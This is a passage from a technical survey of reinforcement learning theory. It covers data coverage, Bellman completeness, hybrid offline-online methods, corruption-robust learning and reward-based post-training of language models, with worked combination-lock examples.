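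Song, Bagnell and Singh also prove a guarantee that does not require admissible data. Let $C^{\mathrm f}$ be the largest ratio of the comparison policy's state occupancy to the forward policy's. With $N$ backward samples per step, the final shortfall is at most of order

$$C^{\mathrm f}\,H\sqrt{\frac{H^2 A \log|\mathcal F|}{N}}$$

The recorded data affects this bound only through the forward policy learned from it, and specifically through whether that policy still covers the best path. On the benign data, a forward policy with a 12% success rate gives a $C^{\mathrm f}$ of about 8, so the backward pass had ample coverage. The same explanation fits the hammer task, where the forward policy rarely succeeded but usually got close.

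This suggests a simple test for tasks with a single reward at the end. If the forward policy sometimes earns the reward, it must be reaching the states that the backward pass needs. If it never earns the reward, the rewards don't show whether it falls just short, as it often did with the nail, or misses the path altogether.

### What resets add

Song, Bagnell and Singh leave open whether there is a fundamental gap between reset access and trace access. The answer depends partly on what a reset can do. In their model, the learner can start in any state. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, a 2025 study of computational requirements, uses a weaker reset that can return the learner only to observations it has already seen.

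Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024), in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, show that even the weaker kind of reset access, the kind used in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, is valuable. A learner that sees only one next state after an action cannot easily tell whether its value estimate was wrong or the outcome was unusual. If it can return to the same state and repeat the action, it can average over many outcomes. With low coverability, it then needs only a class of value functions that contains $Q^\star$, whereas known methods with trace access need stronger conditions such as Bellman completeness. Nobody has shown that trace access requires those conditions, so the comparison suggests, but does not prove, that resets let a learner succeed under weaker assumptions.

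Resetting to chosen states has also helped in practice. Mhammedi and colleagues note that Go-Explore, which returns to states it has already seen, beat the best agents without resets on Montezuma's Revenge by a wide margin. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) reports considerably faster learning when episodes can start in states chosen using expert data.

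*The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* proves a gap for learners that have only a class of policies. It describes a rich-observation lock and a dataset with a coverage of 6 that includes states no policy can reach. A deterministic algorithm that must return a policy from the class needs exponentially many samples, even if it can start episodes from states drawn from the data. Trace access with the same recorded states is weaker, so the bound applies there too. If the learner can also return to any state it has seen, polynomially many samples are enough, because it can test one observation repeatedly and work out which hidden state produced it. The proof relies on a policy class that does not contain the best policy, so it does not settle the question for learners with value functions, such as FOOBAR.

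Backward learning can be inefficient even when the data is admissible. The same paper considers a policy class that contains the best policy but not always the best response to a flawed policy for the later steps. Backward learning from admissible data with coverage $C$ then succeeds with a number of samples that grows like $C^{O(H)}$, and an example shows that this method cannot avoid exponential growth in $H$.

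In the example, every policy in the class takes the same action in all the states of a given step, and the state on the best path makes up only $1/C$ of the data. At the last step, the right action gains $C\epsilon$ in that state, or $\epsilon$ averaged over the data. If the learner's estimates are accurate only to within $\epsilon$, it can miss this gain and choose the wrong action. The best path then looks less valuable from the step before, so the learner gives it up there for a smaller gain in a more common state. The loss grows by a factor of roughly $C$ at each earlier step.

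FOOBAR avoids this problem by assuming its function class contains the value functions of all policies, so it can choose a different action in each state. The example has only on the order of $H^2$ states, and a different algorithm can solve it from the same starting states with polynomially many samples. The data is admissible and covers the best path, so the need for exponentially many samples comes from learning backwards with too restricted a policy class.

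## Data that covers the path and still misleads the learner

The guarantees for Hy-Q and FOOBAR require the learner's class of value functions to be Bellman complete. A table with a separate entry for every state and action always meets this condition, but a neural network may not, because a sample from one state also changes its estimates for others. When the condition fails, even data with excellent coverage can lead the learner to the wrong policy.

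### Realizability and Bellman completeness

A class $\mathcal F$ of candidate value functions is realizable if it contains the true $Q^\star$. Completeness is a stronger condition. The backup of a candidate $f$ is the function that one step of the value recursion produces from it:

$$(\mathcal T f)(s,a) = \mathbb E\left[r + \max_{a'} f(s',a')\right]$$

The class is complete if it contains the backup of every candidate in it. Completeness matters because fitting values backwards is a chain of regressions, each with the backup of the previous estimate as its target. If that estimate is slightly wrong, a class that is only realizable may not contain its backup. As Jiang and Xie explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a class that contains the right answer is enough in supervised learning but often isn't in reinforcement learning.

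In one example, a problem has 100 steps, two states $u$ and $v$, and rewards that average zero. Episodes start in $u$, and every action leads to $v$. The learner has one number $w$ per step and estimates the values of $u$ and $v$ as $w$ and $2w$. The true values are all zero, so the learner's function class is realizable with $w = 0$. But the backup of $(w, 2w)$ is $(2w, 2w)$, which is outside the class unless $w$ is zero.

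Suppose half the data at each step comes from each state, and noise in the rewards leaves the learner with $w = 0.01$ at the last step. One step earlier, it chooses the $w'$ that minimises

$$(w' - 2w)^2 + (2w' - 2w)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad w' = \tfrac{6}{5}\,w$$

The error grows by 20% per step and reaches about 690,000 at the first step, even though every policy has an expected return of zero. More data would shrink the initial error but not its growth rate. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published a similar example in 1996.

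Measured over states, this data has a coverage value of 2 for every policy. The problem comes from the later data at $u$, which no policy visits after the first step. If the later data came only from $v$, the regression would give $w' = w$ and the error would stay at 0.01.

Enlarging the class can also do harm, because adding a single function can destroy completeness (*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*). In the example, the class that contains only the zero function is complete, but adding the candidate $(1, 2)$ makes the class incomplete because $(2, 2)$ is missing. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) describes completeness as very restrictive and unlikely to hold in practice. It analyses the cases between full completeness and the extreme violations for which exponential lower bounds exist.

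A learner can avoid value functions by importance sampling, which weights each recorded episode by how many times more likely its actions are under the new policy than under the recording policy. In lock data from someone who acts randomly 1% of the time, each success gets a weight of $0.991^{-100}$, or about 2.5, so the method works well. But it fails on a trivial problem that Jiang and Xie describe, with one state, two actions and uniformly random recordings. Over 100 steps, a deterministic policy matches only one recorded episode in $2^{100}$. Value functions avoid this by using the fact that all these action sequences pass through the same state.

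### Two candidates that the data cannot separate

In 2019, Chen and Jiang conjectured that good coverage and realizability together do not guarantee efficient offline learning. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*. Their example has only one real decision. (The numbers here leave out their discount factor.)

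The learner chooses between a safe action worth 3/8 and a gamble. The gamble leads to a random state from a hidden subset of a very large set of middle states. No policy can reach the other middle states. From a reachable middle state, the next state is either X, with a reward of 1, or Y, with a reward of 0. From an unreachable one, it is either Z or Y. The problem comes in two versions:

| | Poor gamble | Good gamble |
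|---|---|---|
| Share of middle states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a reachable state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unreachable state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of every middle state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Best first action | Safe | Gamble |

The learner's class has two functions, one for each version. Later actions make no difference, so the class contains the value function of every policy, which is more than realizability requires. The data contains equal numbers of samples from each middle state and none from Z. Its coverage coefficient is still at most 16 for every policy, because no policy can reach Z.

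In both versions, the recorded middle states lead to X 1/8 of the time, to Z 3/8 of the time and to Y half the time. Both candidates fit these figures. Under the low candidate, X is worth 1 and Z is worth 1/3, so the average value of the next state is $1/8 + 3/8 \times 1/3 = 1/4$, which equals the candidate's value for a middle state. Under the high candidate, X and Z are both worth 1, so the average is $1/8 + 3/8 = 1/2$, which also matches. The reward in Z would distinguish the two candidates, but the data does not include it.

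The learner can tell the versions apart only when the same middle state turns up more than once. For example, one sample may show the gamble leading to a certain state, and another may show where that state leads. With a million middle states and 1,000 samples, the chance that some middle state appears twice is about 15%. Foster and colleagues prove that every algorithm needs at least on the order of $S^{1/3}$ samples, where $S$ is the number of states. The constant in their bound is small, so for a million states the proof rules out success only with about five samples or fewer. The calculation with repeated states suggests that the true number is closer to $\sqrt S$. Either way, the number of samples needed grows without limit as $S$ grows, even though the coverage and the number of candidates stay fixed.

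An online learner can try the gamble 50 times and then tell a 1/4 chance of reaching X from a 1/2 chance with about 97% reliability, however many states there are. Telling them apart would be almost as easy for an offline learner if all the recorded middle states were reachable. Foster and colleagues use the term over-coverage for data that includes states no policy reaches. Coverage does not detect these states because it only measures whether the data includes enough of what a policy visits.

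The class is realizable but far from complete. In the good-gamble version, the backup of the low candidate is 1/2 in reachable middle states and 1/6 in unreachable ones, so a complete class would need a separate function for every possible subset of reachable states, and there are exponentially many in $S$. Sample bounds that grow with the logarithm of the class size would grow in proportion to $S$.

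The counterexample depends on the random transitions. In a deterministic problem, realizability and coverage of all policies are enough, because the learner can choose the candidate with the smallest squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. That method solves the example with $u$ and $v$ and rules out a counterexample of this kind on the standard lock. With random transitions, the squared difference also includes the variance of the next state's value. In the gamble problem, the squared difference averages 0.10 over middle states for the low candidate and 0.25 for the high one, whichever version is true, so the method always chooses the low candidate.

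Stronger coverage also helps. Xie and Jiang showed in 2021 that realizability is enough if the data covers every state that any transition can lead to, including transitions from unreachable states. To meet this condition, the gamble data would have to include Z, and the learner could work out the answer from the reward there.

### Admissible data can fail too

Admissible data, which comes from a mixture of policies, contains no unreachable states, but Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound for it too. They stack many layers of middle states, so that the hidden part of one layer leads to the next layer instead of to Z. Every state is now reachable, but with $L$ layers the chance of reaching Z is only about $2^{-L}$, so a dataset of realistic size will probably not include it. The data can also heavily over-represent states that a policy would rarely visit, which is a weaker form of over-coverage.

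With coverage $C$ and discount factor $\gamma$, any algorithm then needs at least on the order of

$$\min\left\{\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\; 2^{C/32},\; 2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\right\}$$

samples. At $C = 64$, the smallest value the theorem allows, the middle term is only 4, but at $C = 640$ it is about a million. The result therefore rules out a guarantee that is polynomial in coverage and horizon and independent of the number of states, but it does not show that admissible data with very good coverage is dangerous.

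Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data*, object that this data is still unnatural because it comes only from the first two steps of an episode. They require the data at every step to match the occupancy of a single policy. They show that even then, estimating the value of a given policy can take a number of samples exponential in the horizon, with only two actions and coverage of order $H^3$. Recording complete episodes does not help in the worst case. Their theorem concerns evaluating a policy, which is not quite the same task as finding a good one.

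Their explanation also applies to the gamble. If no candidate function distinguishes two states, and the learner rarely sees either one twice, it has to treat them as one state. Merging all the middle states makes the gamble appear to lead to Z 3/8 of the time. The data has no samples from Z, so coverage is infinite in the merged problem even though it is 16 in the original problem. Jia and colleagues prove that coverage after merging determines how many samples evaluation needs in the worst case.

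Generalisation can also mislead a learner that already has good value estimates. In *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent*, Li, Jiang and Zhang (2026) study a policy whose parameters affect many states. A natural way to improve such a policy is to maximise its estimated value averaged over the recorded states, with a penalty for large changes. They construct a problem with covering data and an accurate value function in which every policy this method produces from the second round on falls short by at least 1/2, even with unlimited data. The method can fail because gains in some states can offset a loss in states that a good policy often visits. Li, Jiang and Zhang also prove guarantees for an update based on least-squares regression, where the errors are squared and so cannot cancel this way.

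### Fitting recorded data and fresh returns together

We call data "benign" for an algorithm if it covers a good policy and does not mislead that algorithm. (This is not a standard term.) Data that is not benign may still be useful to a hybrid learner, which can check its estimates against new experience. In most of the failures so far, the learner has only the recorded data.

Zhou, Sekhari and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Data Enhanced On-Policy Policy Gradient with Provable Guarantees*, propose an algorithm called Hybrid Actor-Critic. In each round it runs its current policy $\pi$ and records the return $y$ that follows each sampled state and action. It then estimates the policy's values by repeating the regression

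$$f_k \leftarrow \arg\min_f \;\frac1m\sum_{\text{recorded}}\big(f(s,a) - r - f_{k-1}(s',\pi)\big)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{\text{fresh}}\big(f(s,a) - y\big)^2$$

where $m$ is the number of samples in each sum, $f_{k-1}(s',\pi)$ averages over the policy's actions, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the fresh returns. Finally, it multiplies each action's probability by $e^{\eta f(s,a)}$ for a small step size $\eta$, and rescales.

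The recorded term uses the previous estimate, so it can introduce errors if the class is not complete. The fresh term uses only returns the learner has observed. In the gamble problem, the fresh returns from gambling average 1/4 or 1/2, and with a large enough $\lambda$ the regression selects the right candidate despite the ambiguous recordings.

The guarantee has two parts. Let $C_{\text{off}}$ be the measure of coverage from the Hy-Q analysis, based on prediction errors, and let $C_{\text{on}}$ be the largest ratio of a good policy's occupancy to that of any policy the learner might run. After $T$ rounds, leaving out horizon factors and logarithms, the average shortfall is at most of order

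$$\sqrt{\frac{\min\{C_{\text{on}},\,C_{\text{off}}^2\}}{T}} \;\text{ with completeness,}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{on}}}{T}} \;\text{ without it.}$$

Zhou and colleagues call the result doubly robust because the learner keeps the usual guarantee for on-policy policy gradients when the offline conditions fail. Unlike Hy-Q's guarantee, it does not depend on the bilinear rank of the environment.

On the lock, however, the on-policy guarantee gives no useful bound if episodes start in $g_1$. A policy that always fails at the first step never reaches $g_2$, so $C_{\text{on}}$ is infinite. It is finite only if the starting distribution already covers the states a good policy visits, as Kakade and Langford assumed of their restart distribution. The fallback can therefore protect a learner from misleading offline data only if the learner has good starting states.

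### The hybrid method on the lock

Zhou and colleagues tested HNPG, a version of the algorithm with a neural network policy, on a lock with rich observations and ten underlying actions. The learner outputs ten numbers, which the environment turns into probabilities for the ten actions. This rules out Hy-Q, which has to find the best action in a list. The recorded data comes from a policy that takes the right action except with probability $1/H$. About a third of the recorded episodes earn the reward, so coverage is about 3.

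In another version, each hidden state corresponds to one class of photographs in CIFAR-100, and the learner receives features of a random photograph from that class. The comparison methods were TRPO, an on-policy policy gradient method that uses no recorded data, and RLPD, the off-policy hybrid method from the hammer task. A lock counted as solved if the method earned the reward more than half the time within 100 million online samples.

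| Method | Longest lock solved, standard observations | Longest lock solved, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | None | None |
| RLPD | 15 | 5, with difficulty |
| HNPG | 50 | 30 |

HNPG solved every lock in the tests. The longest lock with standard observations had 50 steps and took about 30 million online samples, and the longest with photographs had 30 steps and took about 10 million. TRPO failed even at five steps. An on-policy method can therefore solve much longer locks than it usually can if it also fits its value estimates to data that covers the path.

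The comparison with RLPD is harder to interpret. On the five-step photograph lock, RLPD's prediction error on fresh data grew quickly while its error on recorded data stayed stable, which is consistent with a failure of completeness. But these measurements come from a single run, and the two methods also differ in how they update their policies and how often they reuse old samples.

It is also unclear how badly completeness fails in the photograph lock. A classifier with the same type of network correctly identified 78% of training photographs and 72% of test photographs, but it had to choose among 100 classes, while HNPG only has to tell a few states apart at any one step of the lock. To open a 30-step lock half the time, HNPG must choose the right action with a typical probability of about 98% per step, so it must have distinguished the states that mattered quite well. HNPG succeeded even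 though the theory gives no guarantee for a narrow starting distribution and an incomplete class, which suggests that mild violations do little harm.

### Exploring what the data leaves out

A hybrid learner does not need data that covers a good policy if it can explore the missing parts by itself. For example, on the deterministic lock with 100 steps and ten actions, the optimistic learner that maps the lock fails at most 1,990 times without data, because every failure includes a new state-action pair. If recordings show every action in both states for the first 90 steps, only 200 pairs are left to explore. If the recordings show only the dead states, their coverage coefficient for the best policy is infinite, but they still reduce the maximum number of failures from 1,990 to 1,000.

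Wagenmaker and Pacchiano (2022), in *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into an algorithm for linear MDPs, where rewards and transitions are linear in known features of each state and action. The algorithm aims to fill the gaps in the data with as few online episodes as possible, giving priority to policies that could still be nearly optimal. With useless data, its guarantee is about as good as the best one for purely online learning, whereas Hy-Q's guarantee can become much worse than that when coverage is poor.

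They also describe a small problem in which neither offline data nor online exploration is enough by itself. After the first move, the learner is in one of two states. Choosing well in one state requires many samples, which the data contains. Choosing well in the other requires only a few, but the data includes just one of its three actions. Suppose the learner may fall short of the optimum by at most 0.01. Ignoring constants, an offline learner can fall short by 0.1, an online learner needs 10,000 episodes, and their hybrid algorithm needs about 1,600.

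Their learner must also be able to verify that its policy is nearly optimal, which requires data that covers more than a good policy. For example, recordings of someone who always takes a safe exit contain no information about the lock behind it. A purely offline learner may return the best policy without being able to verify that it is the best.

Tan and Xu (2024), in *A Natural Extension To Online Algorithms For Hybrid RL With Limited Coverage*, use a simpler method, which is to add the recorded data to GOLF's dataset before the first episode. Divide the states and actions into a part that the $N_{\text{off}}$ recorded episodes cover and a part that the learner must explore. The total loss over $N_{\text{on}}$ online episodes is then, up to logarithms, of order

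$$H^2\sqrt{N_{\text{on}}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{N_{\text{on}}}{N_{\text{off}}}\,c_{\text{off}}} + \sqrt{c_{\text{on}}}\right)$$

where $c_{\text{off}}$ measures coverage of the first part for all policies and $c_{\text{on}}$ measures how hard the second part is to explore. This holds for every possible division, and the learner doesn't need to know the best one. If the data is useless, everything goes in the second part and the ordinary online bound remains.

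Tan and Xu also simulated forest management with four states and two actions. The recorded policy did the opposite of the best policy 60% of the time and acted at random otherwise. An optimistic learner that started with this data explored the poorly covered part more thoroughly than one that started without it. The recorded choices were bad, but the transitions were genuine, and a learner using a four-state table can't generalise wrongly from one state to another.

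Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need*, show that the shortfall of the final policy is of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_{\text{off}}/C + N_{\text{on}}}}$$

where $C$ is their own measure of how well the data covers the best policy. If $C$ is 2.5, then 10,000 recorded episodes are worth 4,000 fresh ones, and as $C$ grows their value falls towards zero. They also prove a lower bound of the same order.

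Recordings of the best policy are ideal for finding a good final policy, but Huang and colleagues find that recordings of worse policies do more to reduce losses during learning, because the learner then doesn't have to try those policies itself. In one of their experiments, an optimistic learner lost slightly more with data from the best policy than with no data, because it favoured actions that were rare in the recordings. This would not happen on a lock whose largest possible return is known, since a recorded success would prove that no policy can do better.

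These methods do not require coverage, but misleading data can still slow them down when their other assumptions fail. Suppose Tan and Xu's algorithm is run on the poor-gamble version of the earlier problem with a million recorded samples, half of them from middle states. The high candidate predicts 1/2, so the learner gambles. Each fresh episode counts against that candidate, but each recorded middle state counts in its favour by the same average amount. The learner therefore keeps gambling for about 500,000 episodes, whereas 50 would have been enough without the recorded samples. Their theorem does not apply because the class is not complete and no policy could have produced the data. Hybrid Actor-Critic averages its recorded and fresh samples separately, so adding more recorded samples does not give them more weight.

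### Altered records

All these hybrid guarantees assume that the recorded transitions are genuine. One false record can defeat the optimistic learner on a deterministic lock. If a record shows the right first action leading to $d_2$, and the learner has already learned that the dead chain is worthless, it will never try that action. A learner designed for random outcomes would still try an action that has only a few records, but enough false records would mislead it too.

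Research on corrupted data usually considers an attacker who can inspect the whole dataset and alter a fixed share of it, as in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026). *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that a guarantee for data that covers everything becomes vacuous once this share exceeds the share of data in the least covered part. Suppose a lock dataset contains all 20 state-action pairs equally often at each step. An attacker who controls 5% of one step's data can rewrite every sample of the right action at that step. On a lock with 100 steps, this is only 0.05% of the dataset. The usual model applies the limit to each step separately, which rules out this concentrated attack.

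Below that threshold, the harm is roughly proportional to the amount of corruption and shrinks with better coverage. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) proves upper and lower bounds of this form that differ by a factor of about $H$. The algorithm in Ye and Yang (2023), *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, needs data that covers only one good policy, but the total amount of corruption must be known in advance.

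The table compares what different types of learner require of recorded data. Except in the last row, it assumes that the records are genuine.

| Type of learner | What the recorded data must provide | What else the guarantee needs |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Whole episodes from a policy close to the one it evaluates | Known action probabilities |
| Offline value fitting | Coverage of every policy | Completeness |
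| Offline value fitting with pessimism | Coverage of a good policy | Completeness or a similar condition |
| Offline learning with realizability only | Coverage of every state that any transition can lead to | $Q^\star$ in the class |
| Backward learning with resets | States that cover a good policy | Reset access and a suitable class |
| FOOBAR | States that cover a good policy and look admissible to its discriminators | Completeness and trace access |
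| Hy-Q | Coverage of a good policy | Completeness and low bilinear rank |
| Hybrid Actor-Critic | Coverage of a good policy, or nothing if the starting distribution covers one | Completeness in the first case only |
| Optimistic hybrid methods | No coverage; better data saves exploration | Completeness or linear structure |
| Corruption-robust offline methods | Coverage that is large compared with the corrupted share | A limit on corruption, which some methods must know |

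## Language models: the pretrained model as the source of coverage

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often train such models on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. The task resembles a combination lock in which the actions are tokens or whole reasoning steps. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that completes 100 steps correctly but makes an error in the final calculation and receives a reward of 0.

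With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, choosing tokens uniformly at random would produce a particular 20-token text about once in $10^{94}$ attempts. Yet reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers works for texts thousands of tokens long, so the combination-lock model must omit something relevant to language models.

### How well the lock fits

Each text is a separate state, and nothing marks the texts from which the right answer cannot be reached. The problem is therefore more like the tree with one rewarded leaf than the visible lock.

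Reasoning in text is easier than the tree because many texts lead to the right answer, and a wrong step is seldom final, since the model can abandon it and start again. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) finds that words such as "wait" and "however" often open a new line of reasoning. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) points out that later steps can compensate for a wrong one, so a right answer, unlike a reward on the lock, does not prove that every step was correct.

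Reset access also requires no extra work. The next state is the previous text plus one token, so a developer can start the model from any partial text.

The largest difference is that pretraining on a large body of human text has already made sensible continuations more likely, so the model does not start from uniform play. It gives a right answer with some probability $p$, and a developer who samples repeatedly sees the first one after $1/p$ attempts on average. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, all of which must be right, and the model gets each right independently with the same probability. The last column of the table is for samples drawn in groups of eight.

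| Chance of a right step | Chance of a right answer | Average samples to the first right answer | Groups with no right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 82% | 1.2 | Almost none |
| 0.9 | 12% | 8 | 35% |
| 0.7 | 0.08% | 1,253 | 99.4% |
| 0.5 | About one in a million | 1,048,576 | 99.9992% |

$1/p$ is a coverage value in the same sense as for recorded data. If the target policy is the pretrained model restricted to its right answers, each right answer is $1/p$ times as likely under the target policy as under the pretrained model, so the largest ratio is $1/p$. The pretrained model, usually called the base model, therefore supplies the coverage that a person's recorded data supplied for the lock.

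*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines response coverage as the average of $1/p$ over problems, where $p$ is the model's chance of giving a best possible response. Hard problems dominate this average. If the model has a 12% success rate on half the problems and a one-in-a-million rate on the other half, it succeeds 6% of the time overall, but its response coverage is about 500,000.

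### Where the coverage comes from

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, which doesn't obviously give right answers a reasonable probability. To study the connection, *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) considers, for a number of samples $N$, the fraction of texts drawn from the training distribution that are at least $N$ times as likely under that distribution as under the model. If a policy that solves the task replaces the training distribution, this fraction is, up to constants, the shortfall that remains after drawing $N$ responses from the model and keeping the best.

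Pretraining is usually measured by the average prediction error over a whole text, which grows with the length of the text. Judged by this error alone, the number of samples needed would grow exponentially with length. Chen and colleagues prove that coverage can improve faster than the error suggests and need not get worse with length. In their experiments on a graph reasoning task, the error at the end of training grew in proportion to length, while coverage stayed about the same. Coverage also predicted success with many samples better than the error did, and sometimes got worse while the error was still improving.

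They could measure coverage because they had built the training distribution, which nobody can do for ordinary text. Their theory also assumes that the training data contains good responses to the task, so the people who wrote the text have already done the exploring, as the expert did for the lock datasets.

### Groups in which every answer is wrong

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same problem and compares them with one another. Response $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets the advantage

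$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where $G$ is the size of the group. The update makes every token of a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When all the answers are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, so every numerator is 0. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which is also 0.) The group then gives no reward signal, just as a batch without a reward gives a policy gradient learner none on the lock.

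With groups of eight and a 0.9 chance of getting each step right, about two groups in three contain a right answer. At 0.5 per step, only about one group in 131,000 does. Advantages are zero when a group's answers are all right, just as when they are all wrong, so the model learns only from problems it solves some of the time.

### What a cleverer algorithm can save

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) distinguishes the number of responses an algorithm must check from the number it must generate. Some exploration methods need only a polynomial number of checks however poor the base model's coverage is, but the paper proves that the number of generated responses can't be bounded in the same way.

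The proof hides one good response among a very large number. The learner can find out about responses only by sampling them, either from the base model or from a version of it with different parameters. It can sample from the base model until the hidden response appears, which takes about as many samples as the coverage value. Or it can search for parameters that make the response likely, which takes a number of samples exponential in the number of parameters. The only other way out is to check a constant fraction of all possible responses. (The bound has a ceiling, because the objective penalises policies that move far from the base model.)

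The same paper gives an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that comes close to this limit. It generates many responses but checks one only if its features differ enough from those of the responses already checked. This saves meaningful effort when checking requires a laboratory test or an expert's time, but little when a program only compares two numbers.

Generation takes much less computation if the learner can explore step by step. With a chance of 0.5 per step, the ratio is about a million for a whole 20-step answer but only 2 for a single step. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi prove that if the learner can reset to partial texts, the single-step ratio can replace the whole-answer ratio in the running time. The proof also assumes that a policy of the same simple form can represent the best behaviour token by token.

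*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) finds a similar limit for policy gradients. Where the base model is not significantly better than choosing actions uniformly at random, improving it may take exponentially many updates.

### Training can lose the coverage it started with

The base model's coverage applies only at the start of training. After that, the responses come from the current policy, which may give the best response less probability than the base model did.

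Suppose a problem has one excellent answer with reward 1, one decent answer with reward 0.9, and a huge number of worthless answers with reward 0. The base model gives the excellent answer one time in six and the decent one half the time, and the worthless answers share the remaining third. The average reward is 0.62. A policy gradient changes each answer's parameter in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is $\tfrac16 \times 0.38 = 0.064$ for the excellent answer and $\tfrac12 \times 0.28 = 0.142$ for the decent one.

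The decent answer gains more because it is three times as common. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the excellent answer becomes less likely even as the average reward rises. If the learner follows the exact gradient, the excellent answer's probability falls below 0.3% before it recovers. With steps of size 0.2, the recovery takes tens of thousands of updates. Sampling from the base model would find the excellent answer in six attempts on average.

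Huang, Jiang and colleagues call this coverage collapse and prove that it can be exponentially bad. In their construction, the base model's response coverage is at most 6, but it rises to order $e^{c/\sqrt{\epsilon}}$, for a constant $c$, on the way to a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best. A penalty for moving away from the base model does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal policy is too weak to stop the collapse.

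Their remedy is to use a strong penalty but measure it from the most recent policy, updating this reference at intervals. If each round finds the exact optimum, round $t$ multiplies the base model's probabilities by $e^{t\eta r}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the reward and $\eta$ sets the size of a round. The shortfall is then at most $\log C/(\eta t)$, where $C$ is the base model's response coverage. In the example with $\eta = 1$, the excellent answer never becomes less likely and reaches 90% probability after 33 rounds. Each round takes many gradient steps, but for a simplified version of PPO on fixed features, the total is still polynomial and the number of samples grows in proportion to $C$.

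The example depends on rewards strictly between 0 and 1. With one problem and a reward of 0 or 1, the average reward is the probability of a right answer, so response coverage cannot worsen when the average reward rises. It can worsen when there are several problems, even if every reward is 0 or 1. If training raises the success rate on an easy problem from 50% to 90% and lowers it on a hard one from 1% to 0.01%, the average reward rises by about 20 percentage points while response coverage worsens from 51 to about 5,000.

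Huang, Xu and colleagues observed a smaller-scale loss of this sort in real training. During GRPO training, their models gradually stopped using words such as "wait", which had been low-probability alternatives. An entropy bonus made the problem worse because it also raised the probability of words that made no sense in context. When they protected only the plausible rare words, a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 60.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.7 points above earlier methods.

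### When a final reward teaches the right steps

Even a steady supply of right answers does not guarantee that the model learns the right steps. Barzilai and colleagues model reasoning as a choice, at each step, from a fixed set of operations that the model can already perform. They show that training on right answers makes an operation more likely at a given step exactly when this ratio is above 1:

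$$\rho = \frac{\Pr(\text{right answer} \mid \text{operation chosen})}{\Pr(\text{right answer} \mid \text{operation not chosen})}$$

If the correct operations keep a clear advantage, the number of updates grows only with the square of the number of steps. This count excludes the attempts needed to find right answers, because the analysis assumes that the learner resamples each problem until it gets one. On the plain lock, the ratio of the success rate with the correct action to the rate without it is infinite, since no attempt succeeds without that action, but each update would need $A^H$ attempts.

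The ratio matters more when wrong reasoning can succeed. Suppose a yes-or-no question needs 20 correct steps, and a model that makes any mistake has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If the model gets each step right half the time, the ratio for the first correct step is 1.000002, which is far too close to 1 for the difference to be detectable. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, the ratio is about 1.14.

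A shortcut can push the ratio below 1. Suppose guessing from the form of the question gives the right answer 30% of the time, while the proper first step must be followed by 19 more correct steps. A model with a 90% chance of getting each step right completes those 19 in 13.5% of attempts, so its first updates shift it toward the guess. With a 95% chance per step, it completes them in 38% of attempts, and the first updates shift it toward the proper step. Barzilai and colleagues prove that a weak base model can settle permanently on wrong steps in this way.

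### Does training add new abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a model anything it could not already do. They often compare models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is right. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) reports a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that trained models score higher when $k$ is small, but their base models overtake them when $k$ reaches the hundreds. On two mathematics benchmarks, with up to 1,024 samples per problem, only 0–1% of problems were solvable by the trained model but not by its base model.

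Yang compared 20 released models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) with their base models. Each model answered every physics and mathematics problem eight times within a fixed length limit. Yang divided the change in success rate into three parts: finishing within the limit, answering correctly more often when finished, and solving problems that the base model finished all eight times but always got wrong. The third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets, after subtracting the problems for which the roles were reversed.

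When the length limit was tight, most of the change came from finishing more answers, but when the base model had enough room, the gain came from getting more answers right. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, about five still appeared to be beyond the base model after Yang resampled them or read the solutions. The small sample of eight attempts per problem makes this result stronger, because a base model that solves a problem 5% of the time fails all eight attempts two times in three. Some apparently new abilities are therefore ones the base model already had.

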